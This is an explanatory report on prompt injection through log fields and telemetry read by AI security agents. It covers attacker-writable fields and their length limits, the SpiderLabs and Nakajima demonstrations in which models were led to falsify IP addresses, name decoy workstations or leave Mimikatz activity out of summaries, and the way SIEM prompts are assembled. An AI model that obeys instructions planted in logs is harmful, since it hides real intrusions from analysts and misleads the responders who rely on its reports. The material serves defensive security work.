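# Prompt injection through log fields and telemetry read by security agents

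## How security logs come to be read by language models

Prompt injection through logs is an attack on language models that read security records. An outsider sends a request to a company's website and puts a sentence meant for a model in a part of the request that the website logs. A model that later reads the log to judge whether the request was hostile may treat the sentence as an instruction, or as a note from the security team, and report that nothing is wrong.

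### Logs, alerts and the SOC

A log is a record of events in an organisation's computers, networks and cloud services. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide it into entries. Each entry holds information about one event, meaning any observable occurrence in a computing asset. A failed login produces an entry, and so does a visit to a web page. An invented, simplified one might look like this:

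```
time=2026-03-04T10:12:07Z  source=203.0.113.9  method=GET  path=/login
status=403  user_agent="ExampleBrowser/1.0"
```

The server supplies the time, the visitor's network address and the status code (403 means it refused the request). The visitor supplies the path and the user agent (the browser's description of itself), and the server copies whatever it receives. Fields like these, whose text an outsider or intruder can choose, are attacker-writable fields. Other examples are attempted usernames and the names in domain lookups.

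Logs are one kind of telemetry, the data that systems record about their own activity. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues study attacks on agents that run IT systems. In their usage, telemetry also includes metrics, such as processor use over time, and traces, which follow one request through several services.

A large organisation produces far more log entries than people can read. A single incident may leave millions, according to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026). Organisations therefore use security information and event management (SIEM) software, which collects logs from across the network and makes them searchable. It also looks for trouble by comparing the data with a baseline of normal activity and with preset rules and filters, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*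 (2025). When something stands out, such as a burst of "page not found" errors, the SIEM raises an alert.

The people who receive the alerts work in a security operations centre (SOC). Its role is "to limit the damage to an organisation" by detecting and responding to attacks that get past its preventive controls, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)* (2022). Much of the daily work is triage, or deciding which alerts are real and urgent. In the NCSC article *To SOC or not to SOC?* (2023), David S assigns triage to security analysts, while engineers look after the tooling.

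The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "alert fatigue", in which a team swamped by false positives misses real incidents or reacts to them late. It adds that teams more often collect too much data than too little. Vendors now offer language models to help with triage. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew on 444 responses, 79% of SOCs used some AI or machine learning tool, though only 36% had built one into a defined workflow. Those figures include older kinds of machine learning, so the share of SOCs using a language model to read logs is probably lower.

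### What the models do there

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), a study of prompt injection through log content, considers three outputs: a label for each event, a written summary of an incident, and a recommendation about what to do. Commercial products already produce all three, and some also take action. In this report, a security agent is a language model that reads security data for any of these purposes, with or without tools.

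Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. If it judges the threat real, it marks the alert as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it marks it as a false positive and resolves it. Microsoft offers this as a finished product for emails that users report as phishing or malware, and in preview for a set of cloud and identity alerts. Wrongly marking an alert as a false positive is the more serious mistake, because it closes the alert on a real attack, while a wrong "true positive" wastes some of an analyst's time. The agent explains each verdict in writing, but someone has to go back and read the explanation.

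Earlier machine learning tools gave classifications or rankings, as *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* points out, but incident responders also want summaries that reconstruct what happened. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that returns a verdict, a confidence level, a written explanation and suggested next steps. By default, it starts five minutes after an alert and takes about a minute on average. It runs its own searches for further evidence, so it partly chooses which records it reads. It stops after its initial assessment if it judges the alert to be low risk. Google Cloud says the agent has investigated over 5 million alerts.

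Security operations centers (SOCs) automated some of their responses before language models existed. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms follow fixed playbooks to quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke a password. Language models can judge which action fits. Google Cloud is previewing automation that can help contain attacks. The IT-operations agents that Pasquini and colleagues examined can have direct access to a command shell. Some of those agents propose a fix to an engineer, and others carry it out themselves.

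### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and people first understood it as a user typing crafted input into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the prompt. When an application fetches web pages, emails or files and gives them to a model, anyone who can write to those sources can place instructions where the model will read them. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and test applications they built on GPT-4. Their paper already cites Microsoft's Security Copilot as an example of the rush to put models into products.

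Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker plants text for a search to retrieve, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for example by email. Log injection shares features of both, because the attacker sends the request, but the text reaches the model only if retrieval (the step that selects which stored records the model sees) picks that record.

A model may also read an injected sentence and ignore it, so finding a suspicious sentence in a log shows only that someone attempted an attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) emphasizes this distinction between the presence of an injection and the success of an attack.

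Injection attempts succeed because the application joins the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved records into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. This sequence is the model's context, and every token in it passes through the same layers of the network. Developers mark the parts with tags for system, user and tool output, and train models to give some tags more authority than others, but the tags are also text in the same sequence.

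Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models track those tags internally. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they gave the model text that read like a user's request but carried the tag for tool output. The classifiers mostly classified it as user text, which showed that the style had a stronger effect than the tag. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% of the time where it was strongest. The experiments did not use security logs, but a log record usually reaches an agent the same way, as outside text under a tag.

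Could better training produce a model that never mixes them up? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that nobody can guarantee it. Suppose that a piece of text is equally likely to come from the trusted instructions or from outside, and that a detector must guess which from the model's internal representation of it. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

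$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero.

For single tokens the overlap is certain, since a model starts from the same vector for "write" or "should" whoever wrote the word. For the deeper layers, where context has already changed each vector, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap but do not derive it. Those layers matter most in practice, so the proof is weaker than its headline claim. Their full theorem also concerns decisions that change when a text's encoding changes but its meaning does not, and adding an excuse to a log line arguably changes its meaning. The remaining claim is modest and fits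 the experiments: a model of the usual design comes with no guarantee that it can tell where its text came from. The theorem does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to an outside program.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, the language websites use to query their databases. If a program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the query does. The remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it, and the database works out the query's structure before the visitor's text fills the blank. The database then treats that text only as a value, whatever it contains.

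*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places prompt injection in the same family of faults, in which one channel carries both control and data. It also explains why the old remedy does not carry over. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

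In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a cure. David C argues that a language model does not distinguish data from instructions, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". There may therefore never be a fix for prompt injection like the one parameterised queries provided for SQL injection. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage.

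Prompt injection has the same cause as SQL injection, but the remedy for SQL injection does not prevent it. A SIEM can use parameterised queries to store and retrieve a hostile user agent string without ever running it as SQL. That protection ends when the application copies the string, unchanged, into a prompt.

Both sources conclude that ordinary code outside the model has to restrict what the system can do. David C quotes a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This rule is easy enough to accept for an email assistant but severe for a security agent, because the text often comes from an intruder, who should have no privileges at all.

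### The attacker

Pandey and Bhujang set out the basic threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do and know:

- The attacker can send traffic to services that the defender exposes to the internet.
- The attacker has no credentials and no access to the internal network, and cannot alter the logs once the SIEM has them.
- The attacker knows that a model reads the logs somewhere downstream, but not how its prompt is worded.

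The attacker succeeds if the language model labels a malicious event as benign, leaves the attack out of a summary or plays it down, or recommends doing nothing. In this threat model, the language model cannot run commands or change records, so the harm comes through people, who respond late or not at all. The survey figures above suggest that even an attacker with no inside information could reasonably guess that a language model reads the logs.

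Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker who knows less about the target but aims to do more, by getting the agent itself to apply a harmful "fix". The attacker does not know which model the target uses, which inputs end up in telemetry, or whether a human approves the agent's actions, and learns what is possible by probing the public interface. The attack requires only that the target has such an interface and that at least one telemetry record includes something from it. Earlier work on misleading automated defences through telemetry, including that of Molina-Markham and colleagues, assumed an intruder who already had high privileges inside the system.

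In both versions, the attacker never sees the prompt and normally doesn't see the model's answer. This makes the attack harder, because attackers usually have to refine their wording, and David C suggests watching for the failed attempts that result. But sending another request takes almost no effort, and one success may be enough. Pandey and Bhujang did not test attackers who adjust their text based on the model's behavior.

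They argue that logs differ from the web pages and documents studied in earlier research. Delivering the text takes no extra effort, because the defender's systems record the attacker's traffic by design, whereas a planted web page has an effect only if someone retrieves it. Security logs also exist partly to record what attackers do, so their contents should not be presumed benign. Finally, a single request can carry both an attack and text that excuses it, such as an attempt to break into a database accompanied by a sentence claiming that it was only a test.

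The last point seems the most important, because it means the excuse is inside the evidence the model has to examine. Logs are not quite unique in this, since a phishing email also reaches its target at almost no cost and can carry its own excuse to the model that screens it.

### Why this is not log forging

Attackers tampered with logs through their own input long before language models existed. Pasquini and colleagues describe the classic form, log injection, as a flaw in systems that record untrusted input without cleaning or encoding it. In log forging, for example, an attacker might put a line break in a username so that one failed login appears in the file as two entries, the second one fake. Other variants cut a record short or insert control characters that disrupt the software reading it. All of these attacks break the log's format, and a logging system that encodes special characters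 properly can stop them.

Prompt injection needs no broken format. Here is the earlier invented entry again, with a placeholder where the injected text would go:

```
time=2026-03-04T10:12:07Z  source=203.0.113.9  method=GET  path=/login
status=403  user_agent="[a sentence describing this request as an approved test]"
```

The entry has every field in place and matching quotation marks. It is also accurate, since the visitor did send that user agent. A parser will accept it, and an integrity check will show that nobody has altered it since. For this reason, Pasquini and colleagues consider strict log formatting and conventional input cleaning ineffective against their attack. A similar kind of forging occurs at the next step, when injected text imitates the markers that a prompt uses to show where the log data ends. The stored record can still be well formed in that case, and the confusion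 arises only in the model's context.

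## Log fields that outsiders can write

An attacker's text reaches the model through a log field, and fields differ in who can write to them, how much text they keep, what happens to unusual characters, and which log they end up in. Pandey and Bhujang treated six fields as attacker-controlled: the user agent, the requested web address, the payload of a request, the name in a DNS query (a request to look up the network address behind a name), the attempted username, and the "raw message", which usually holds the original text of the whole record. For each malicious log, they chose one of these fields at random and appended the injected text to it. They don't report results by field, so readers cannot tell whether an injection works better in a username than in a user agent.

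The table below arranges the fields by the access an attacker needs. Anyone who can reach a server can write to some of them. Others require a foothold, meaning here the ability to run programs on one of the organisation's machines or to use one of its accounts. Error-reporting services accept text from anyone with a public key, and many applications repeat a user's input in their own error messages. Security products build alert titles and event descriptions from all these fields. A length limit is "documented" if it comes from a standard or the software's documentation, and "measured" if someone sent a long text and checked how much of it the log kept.

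| Field | Who can write it | How much text fits | What happens to the characters | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User agent, referrer | Anyone who can reach the website | About 8,000 bytes each by default (documented) | Plain sentences survive; Apache escapes quotation marks, line breaks and control characters | Web access log |
| Requested address | Anyone who can reach the website | About 8,000 bytes by default (documented) | Browsers replace spaces with codes; Apache escapes the rest as for user agents | Web access log |
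| Attempted Windows username and domain | Anyone who can reach a login service | At least 120 characters each (measured); documentation suggested 20 | Digits survived the length test | Windows event 4625 |
| DNS name | Anyone who can query the organisation's name server, or get one of its machines to look up a name | 255 octets, in labels of up to 63 (documented) | Letters, digits and hyphens survive; other characters may not | DNS query log |
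| Mail greeting | Anyone who can connect to the mail server | 512 octets for the whole line (documented) | Plain text survives | Mail server log |
| Mail headers | Anyone who can send an email | 998 characters a line, over several lines (documented) | Plain text survives; other alphabets may arrive encoded | Mail logs and email security tools |
| Windows command line | Someone with a foothold | 32,767 characters (documented) | Nearly all survive | Windows event 4688, if administrators turn on command-line recording |
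| Linux command line | Someone with a foothold | Long arguments continue over several records (documented) | Arguments containing spaces appear as hexadecimal | Linux audit log |
| PowerShell script text | Someone with a foothold | Long scripts continue over several records (documented) | Comments survive along with the code | Windows event 4104 |
| File and service names | Someone with a foothold | About 255 characters (documented) | Windows forbids some punctuation | Endpoint monitoring, service installation events |
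| Hostname | Someone with a foothold | 63 characters a label (documented) | Letters, digits and hyphens survive | Many network and login records |
| User agent in AWS calls | Someone with AWS credentials | 1 KB by default (documented) | Plain text survives | AWS CloudTrail |
| Error report sent with a public key | Anyone who copies the key | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Error-monitoring service |
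| Application error message | Whoever supplied the input | Depends on the application; almost 14,800 characters in one case (measured) | In that case the server rejected real line breaks | Application log |
| Alert title or description | Whoever wrote the source field | Depends on the template | Depends on the source field and the template | SIEM |

### Fields that need no login

Apache's *mod_log_config*, the manual page for the logging module of a widely used web server, gives several common log formats. The Common Log Format records the visitor's address and username, the time, the first line of the request (which includes the requested address), the status code and the size of the reply. The "combined" format adds the user agent and the referrer, which is the page the visitor claims to have come from. A model that reads a log in the Common Log Format therefore gets the requested address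 but not the user agent. Administrators can also add cookies or any other header, so two websites with the same software may expose different fields.

The HTTP standard's grammar sets no maximum length for a header such as the user agent, but a server may refuse a request with a very long one, according to *long header value*, a test case that sends a server 100,000 bytes in one header. Nottingham (2025) wrote on the HTTP working group's mailing list that implementations and deployments "very much do impose arbitrary limits" on headers.

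Apache limits the first line of a request to 8,190 bytes by default, according to STIG Viewer's *APACHE 2.2 Server for UNIX Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2019), and each header to the same length, according to Tenable's *10.3 Ensure the LimitRequestFieldsize Directive is Set to 1024 or Less*. nginx, another popular server, requires each header line to fit into an 8-kilobyte buffer, according to O'Reilly's *Nginx HTTP Server*. Sysoev (2009), in *default large_client_header_buffers' buffer size should be 8K as compatible with Apache's one*, changed nginx's default to agree with Apache's.

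Eight thousand bytes is room for about 1,300 English words. The hardening rule that Tenable reproduces would limit each header to 1,024 bytes, which is still room for about 170 words. These limits are meant to stop abnormal requests from overloading or confusing a server, which a paragraph of English would not do.

A field can also be longer in the log than it was in the request. Red Hat's *About output size of field in httpd access log* reproduces a support question from a user who found cookies longer than 8,190 bytes in an Apache log, although the server was using the default limit. One possible explanation is escaping, which can turn a single byte into four characters.

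Since version 2.0.46, Apache has escaped special characters in request lines and headers before logging them. It writes control characters as codes, puts a backslash before quotation marks, and replaces line breaks with visible notation. This hinders log forging, but letters, spaces and most punctuation are logged unchanged.

The escaping has also had gaps. In Apache 2.4.63 and earlier, certain logging configurations wrote text from the visitor's encryption software into the log without escaping it, according to a vulnerability entry at Intruder. This text can include the name of the site that the visitor asks for while setting up an encrypted connection. The gap affects only servers whose administrators chose to log these values.

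Outsiders can write to the username field because servers often record login attempts even when the account does not exist. Apache warns that the username in its log "may be bogus" when the status code is 401, which means that the visitor failed to log in.

DNS names are the most restrictive of the common fields. The DNS standard limits a whole name to 255 bytes, including some overhead, which leaves at most 253 written characters. Each label, the part between two dots, can have at most 63. Many programs are also designed for names with only letters, digits and hyphens, so a cautious attacker would have to write an injected sentence as hyphenated words with a dot at least every 63 characters.

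Who can write to a DNS log depends on which server keeps it. An outsider can query the organisation's public name server for any name. The internal server that answers employees' machines is harder to reach, so the outsider needs one of those machines to make the query. Sending an email can trigger one, because the receiving mail server usually looks up the sender's domain. ManageEngine's *AI prompt injection attacks* gives the example of an attacker who registers a domain with the injected text in its name.

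Email also has several fields that outsiders can write. A server delivering mail first sends its name in a greeting, which the receiving server may log. The mail standards allow up to 512 octets for that line. The sender also chooses the subject, the display name and most other headers. Each header line can have up to 998 characters, and a header can continue over several lines.

Wolf Solutions' *smarter model easier to fool*, a post on a personal site, argues that defenders can't just leave all these fields out, because the fields are evidence. This seems right for most of them. The user agent may identify an attack tool, the requested address may contain the attack itself, and a lookalike domain may be the only sign of a phishing email.

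### The SpiderLabs demonstrations

SpiderLabs, a research team at the security company LevelBlue, tested prompt injection through three of these fields on language models in August 2025. It published the first two results that September and the third in 2026, in an updated version of LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*. In each test, an agent with a two-sentence prompt read log records from a database. The prompt told it to help security analysts identify threats and to summarise the logs. SpiderLabs used a different model for each log and did not name the models.

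In the first log, which came from a web server, SpiderLabs added text to the user agent instructing the model to replace the visitor's IP address, 127.0.0.1, with 1.3.3.7 and not mention the change. The model's summary gave the false address and shortened the user agent, leaving out the injected text. When SpiderLabs moved the text to the requested URL, the model again changed the source address and left out the injected text. An analyst who read only the summaries would have seen no sign of the attack.

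For the second log, SpiderLabs used SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The injected text followed "root" in the attempted username. The model reported a failed login by the user root from 1.3.3.7.

The third log was a Windows event 4625, the record of a failed login. This time the aim was to create a false lead, so that analysts would investigate a payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere. With placeholders for the injected text, a shortened version of the record looks like this:

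```
event=4625  result="An account failed to log on"
account_name="Administrator_[instruction to report another workstation and address]"
account_domain="[instruction not to mention the change]"
workstation=LEET  source=127.0.0.1
```

The first problem was fitting enough text into the username and domain fields. The documentation that SpiderLabs found gave a limit of 20 characters for a username, which would allow perhaps 40 in total if the domain field had the same limit. SpiderLabs sent a 30-character username to a Windows machine, and the event recorded all 30 characters. It then sent 120 characters in each field, and all 240 were recorded. It did not look for the upper limit. The text it later used needed this extra room, since it took up about 110 characters in the username and 75 in the domain.

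The mismatch probably occurs because the 20-character limit applies to creating accounts. A failed login doesn't create an account, and Windows records the name that the other machine sent. If that is right, limits on real usernames are also a poor guide to what outsiders can write in other login logs.

The model's summary gave the workstation as PAYROLL and the source as 1.3.3.7, and stated that the login specified no domain. The model then repeated the false address in its recommendations, advising the analyst to check 1.3.3.7 for malicious activity. The false address is more interesting than the false workstation name because Windows takes the source address from the connection, which is much harder to fake. In NTLM, the login protocol in the record, the connecting machine supplies its own workstation name, so an attacker could have written PAYROLL there without involving a model.

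SpiderLabs contacted Microsoft before publishing the third case, in case the company had overlooked the length of the two fields. Microsoft's security response team decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* describes the delay and names Microsoft as the vendor. SpiderLabs had asked about the amount of text Windows records, so the reply shouldn't be read as a judgement on language models that summarise the events.

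The demonstrations show that this can happen, but give little idea of how often. SpiderLabs published one answer for each injected record and did not say how many attempts it made. The models are unnamed, so nobody can repeat the tests on them. The prompt did not warn that log text might be hostile, and the model was given only one record, while a real agent might have hundreds.

Some of the records also look edited or written by hand. All three logs are timestamped 13:37:00, a hacker joke, and the web server returns "success" for an address that ends in a long instruction, when a real server would normally return "not found". This doesn't affect what the models did with the text, but it makes the records weaker evidence of what a server would log. The length test on Windows is stronger evidence because it needed only a real machine and its event log.

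The server defaults above limit how long injected text in a user agent can be, although LevelBlue also claims that it can be any length because the HTTP standard sets no maximum. The limits hardly matter here, because the text in the user agent was about 170 characters, which would fit within even the strict limit of 1,024 bytes.

### Fields that need a foothold

An intruder who can run programs on a machine has much more room for injected text. Windows allows 32,767 characters in the command line that starts a program, according to Microsoft's documentation, and event 4688 can record the command line if administrators turn that option on. Deleting the machine's logs doesn't remove copies that the SIEM has already collected, so the intruder's best remaining option may be to influence whoever reads those copies.

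PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, can log the text of scripts it runs, including comments. The computer skips comments when it runs a script, so an intruder can write anything in them without changing what the script does.

The best-known case of this kind reached a wider audience through Nakajima's slides for a Black Hat Asia 2026 talk, *The Dark Side of Autonomy*. Nakajima mentions a reported success in manipulating the AI summaries that SOC analysts see, and credits it to a blog post by the security company Sygnia on "log prompt poisoning". The slides reproduce part of the script. Its first line downloads and runs Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords. The comments below it, addressed to the model, describe the situation as a test by a red team (people an organisation asks to attack it), state that the analyst sees both the summary and the raw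 log, and instruct the model to write a summary that ignores the obvious signs of Mimikatz.

The comments make the omission sound like part of an authorised exercise, which is more elaborate than SpiderLabs' simple request for a false value. But Nakajima provides less evidence. SpiderLabs printed the models' answers, while Nakajima's slides don't include the resulting summary, the product or model used, or the number of attempts. An analyst who opened the raw log would also have found both the download and the comments, so the attack relies on people trusting the summary and reading no further.

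Nakajima's own experiments used two more places for injected text. The target was a forensic investigation agent that collected evidence through Velociraptor, a tool for inspecting many machines at once. In one scenario, Nakajima created a scheduled task (a program that Windows starts at set times) with a name that suggested Windows updates, and put the injected text in its arguments. The agent read the text when it checked the machine for programs that an intruder had set to restart.

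In the other scenario, the agent was gathering more information about a suspicious connection when a web server sent back the text in a header. The attacker therefore didn't need to write it into a log on the victim's machine. This is unusual, because the text is normally in storage before a model reads it.

Malware authors have also started to write text aimed at AI models. Nakajima quotes an example that Check Point, another security company, found in a malware sample in 2025. The text told the model to forget its instructions and answer that it had detected no malware. The finding shows only that someone attempted this. The attempt targeted AI analysis of files, which is close to the script case.

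The Linux audit system, which records security-relevant actions, writes a command-line argument in hexadecimal if it contains spaces, quotation marks or control characters. An ordinary sentence therefore appears in the raw log as hexadecimal, while words joined by underscores stay readable. Common tools decode the hexadecimal for human readers, so a model may see either version, depending on which one the application passes on. Length is not much of an obstacle to an injection, because the audit system splits a long argument across several records.

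In cloud services, an attacker's foothold may be stolen credentials. CloudTrail, Amazon Web Services' log of actions in a customer's account, records the user agent of the program that made each request, and the caller chooses that text. According to AWS documentation, CloudTrail truncates the field at 1 KB by default. That is less than a web server usually accepts, but about six times as much as SpiderLabs used.

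Names offer less space but appear in more places. A file name can have about 255 characters, and a Windows service name 256. Windows forbids slashes in both, and some other punctuation in file names, but a sentence still fits. A hostname can have up to 63 characters between dots, and older parts of Windows use only the first 15. ManageEngine also lists file metadata and the attributes in Active Directory, the Windows database of an organisation's users and computers. It sells security software and offers no tests of either, so its list is best read as a set of places to check.

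### Public keys and error messages

Many websites use an outside service to collect errors from visitors' browsers. The browser needs a key to submit a report, so the website has to publish one in its pages. Anyone can copy the key and send a report of their own. SC Media reports that researchers found more than 2,700 exposed keys for the monitoring service Datadog and nearly 2,400 for its competitor Sentry.

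A submission key gives the sender more freedom than any field above. A web server adds the true time and source to whatever a visitor sends, but someone with a submission key can report an error that never happened and write both its message and a suggested fix.

Error messages are a more ordinary route. A program that fails to process some input will often quote it, to help whoever has to fix the problem. An invented example:

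```
level=error  service=booking
message="Could not read the date '[text that the visitor typed]'"
```

No standard limits the length of such messages, and each developer decides what to filter. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) shows what can happen when nobody decides what to filter. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that can read its own logs to help with debugging. While setting up a copy, Eye Security noticed thousands of warnings, some containing user agents. The program logged a warning whenever a connection closed early, and included two headers sent by the other side, the user agent and the "origin" (the website a request comes from). The sender didn't need to log in. Eye Security found it could get almost 14,800 characters into the log, nearly twice the usual limit for a header in Apache.

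The server rejected headers with real line breaks, so Eye Security imitated the end of a log record with ordinary characters and put a long set of instructions after it. Eye Security then asked OpenClaw to debug a problem. The assistant read the injected text, warned of a possible prompt injection and took no harmful action. Eye Security could not reliably get a different result, but expected that more persistent attackers might. Because OpenClaw is a general assistant, this case is better evidence of how text gets into logs than of how well security agents resist injected instructions.

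OpenClaw's developers soon fixed the logging by removing control characters from the two headers and limiting their length. GitHub's security advisory, *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), rates the flaw as low in severity. The length limit rules out pages of instructions but would still let a short English sentence through, so the advisory also tells users to treat logs as untrusted when they use AI for debugging.

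### Text built from other fields

A SIEM rarely shows an analyst only the original fields. It gives each alert a title and often a description, and usually builds them from a template:

```
template:     Repeated failed logins for {username} on {host}
alert title:  Repeated failed logins for [text sent as a username] on mail-02
```

The security product wrote most of this title, but the attacker wrote the username copied into it. A defence that marks only the username field as untrusted will miss the copies in the title and the raw message. The raw message may still hold the original text even after a filter has cleaned every separate field. How much of the username reaches the title depends on the product, since a SIEM may shorten long values before anyone sees them.

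Windows events work similarly. The system stores an event's values, such as the account name, and inserts them into a standard description when someone views the event. In the third SpiderLabs record, the attacker's text therefore sits between labels that Microsoft wrote. It seems plausible that a model would give more weight to text in an official title or description, but the pooled results of Pandey and Bhujang can't show whether it does.

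An agent's own summary is another kind of derived text, and may be the hardest to clean. The SpiderLabs summaries contained a false address but not the injected instructions that had put it there. If an analyst pastes such a summary into a ticket that another agent later reads, scanning the summary for injected instructions will find none.

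## From stored record to model prompt

A log entry passes through several programs before a model reads it, and each can shorten the text, change it or leave it out. For example, someone might try to log in to a Windows server called mail-02 with "please water the office plants on friday" as the username, and fail. That sentence is harmless, but an attacker's text would take the same route.

### One failed login, step by step

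Windows finds no account with that name and writes event 4625. In simplified form:

```
event=4625  time=2026-03-04T10:15:22Z  computer=mail-02
account_name="please water the office plants on friday"
account_domain="EXAMPLE"  source=203.0.113.9
```

Windows supplies the time, the computer's name and the source address, and copies the account name and domain from the login request. The 40-character sentence fits in full, since SpiderLabs got Windows to record 120 characters in the account name field. If Windows had applied the 20-character limit for real accounts, the event would contain only "please water the off".

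A collector then sends the event to the SIEM, where a parser sorts the values into named fields. With the field names in Elastic's *Generate attack discoveries from alerts*, part of the documentation for a widely used SIEM, the result might look like this:

```
source.ip     203.0.113.9
host.name     mail-02
user.domain   EXAMPLE
user.name     please water the office plants on friday
message       An account failed to log on. [...] Account Name:
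              please water the office plants on friday [...]
```

The parser has kept the sentence in the username field, and the SIEM has a second copy in the message field, where it stores Windows' readable description of the event. Windows events are fairly easy to parse because Windows keeps each value separate. Plain-text logs are harder because the parser has to work out where the username ends, and part of a username that contains spaces may end up in another field. If parsing fails altogether, a SIEM may keep only the raw line, so the sentence is in the message field but not in the username field.

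Any of these programs may also cut long values short, but few limits would be low enough to affect 40 characters.

Single failed logins are usually too common to be worth an alert. Suppose the SIEM alerts on five failures from one address within a minute, and the person fails five times in that minute. Depending on the rule, the alert may copy every field of an event or only the values that the rule counts, such as the source address and the number of failures. If it copies only those values, the sentence stays in the original events, and a model will read it only if something looks those events up.

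An analyst opens the alert and clicks a button to ask the AI assistant about it. Elastic automatically adds the alert's data to the prompt and lets the analyst check which fields it will share. Some triage agents, such as Microsoft's and Google's, start without a click.

Finally, the application assembles the prompt. It selects fields, replaces some values with placeholders, and joins the result to its own instructions and the analyst's question. With the settings in Elastic's example, the model would receive something like this:

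```
[instructions from the vendor]
[the analyst's question]
source.ip     203.0.113.9
host.name     [placeholder 1]
user.domain   EXAMPLE
user.name     [placeholder 2]
message       An account failed to log on. [...] Account Name:
              please water the office plants on friday [...]
```

The sentence has disappeared from the username field, but the model can still read it in the message.

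### OpenClaw's fix at the logging step

The earliest place to clean the text is the program that writes the log. OpenClaw, the assistant that logged two headers from outside connections, added this kind of cleaning in a fix. According to GitHub, versions before the fix recorded the headers twice, in the readable message and in the structured data attached to it, as in the mock record. Version 2026.2.13, from February 2026, removes control characters and shortens long headers.

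GitLab's Advisory Database classifies the flaw as "Improper Output Neutralization for Logs", a standard category that also covers log forging. The fix suits that category because it makes it harder for a header to disrupt the log's format. But the sentence about the plants has no control characters, so it would probably pass through unchanged.

The flaw's severity score is only 3.1 out of 10. The score is based on an attack that requires a user to act first, here by asking OpenClaw to debug a problem, and that exposes no confidential data. Eye Security did list disclosure of the agent's context as a possible effect, though its own tests did not produce it. A triage agent that starts whenever an alert appears would not need a user to act, so the same logging flaw could be more serious in a SOC.

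Eye Security also recommended a more thorough remedy: stopping AI agents from reading raw logs that contain untrusted input. This could work for a personal assistant, which can do most of its job without logs, but it would leave a security agent with little to read.

### Which fields reach the model

Elastic has two settings for each field, "Allowed" and "Anonymized". It sends a field to the model if "Allowed" is on, and replaces the value with a placeholder if "Anonymized" is also on. The example request in its documentation allows all of the roughly 100 fields it lists and anonymizes only three, which hold the names of the machine, the user, and the user that an action targeted.

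Elastic doesn't label this list as the default, and administrators can change it. But every entry has the same creation time, to the millisecond, which suggests that the software generated them together during installation. Applying the list to the fields that attackers can write gives the following result.

| Text that an attacker can choose | Field in Elastic's example | What the model receives |
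|---|---|---|
| Attempted username | user.name | Placeholder |
| Login domain | user.domain | Plain text |
| Hostname | host.name | Placeholder |
| DNS name | dns.question.name | Plain text |
| Command line | process.command_line, process.args | Plain text |
| File name and path | file.name, file.path | Plain text |
| Full description of the event | message | Plain text |
| User agent, requested address, PowerShell script text | None | Nothing, unless the message repeats it |

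SpiderLabs put part of its injected text in the domain field, and this list would have let that part through. The Windows command line, which can hold far more text, also goes to the model as plain text. The list omits the user agent, although researchers have used that field most often in demonstrations. The user agent could still reach the model inside the message if a parser stored the original web log entry there.

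Elastic describes the masking as a per-field setting, so it presumably doesn't look for copies of a masked value elsewhere. That is why the mock prompt above still contains the sentence.

Masked text can also reappear. Elastic's request includes a table of replacements for restoring the original values, so if an answer includes the placeholder, the analyst can see the attacker's sentence in its place. Analysts can add an answer to a case as a comment with one click. If another agent later reads that comment as ordinary text, masking the username field will have only delayed the injection.

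Elastic's other assistant, for Observability and Search, is meant for teams that keep systems running. It masks nothing by default, and Elastic says that data is "forwarded unchanged" when the masking rules are off. Administrators can also add their own collections of documents to the assistant's knowledge base. When one of those documents matches a search, the assistant sends every field in it to the model, and administrators can't exclude any of them.

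These settings are changing. In 2026, Elastic made a newer AI Agent the default chat in both products and introduced masking profiles that combine rules for fields, text patterns and names. A team that wants to know what its model receives should therefore check the settings on its own system and, preferably, an assembled prompt.

### Privacy masking and injection filtering

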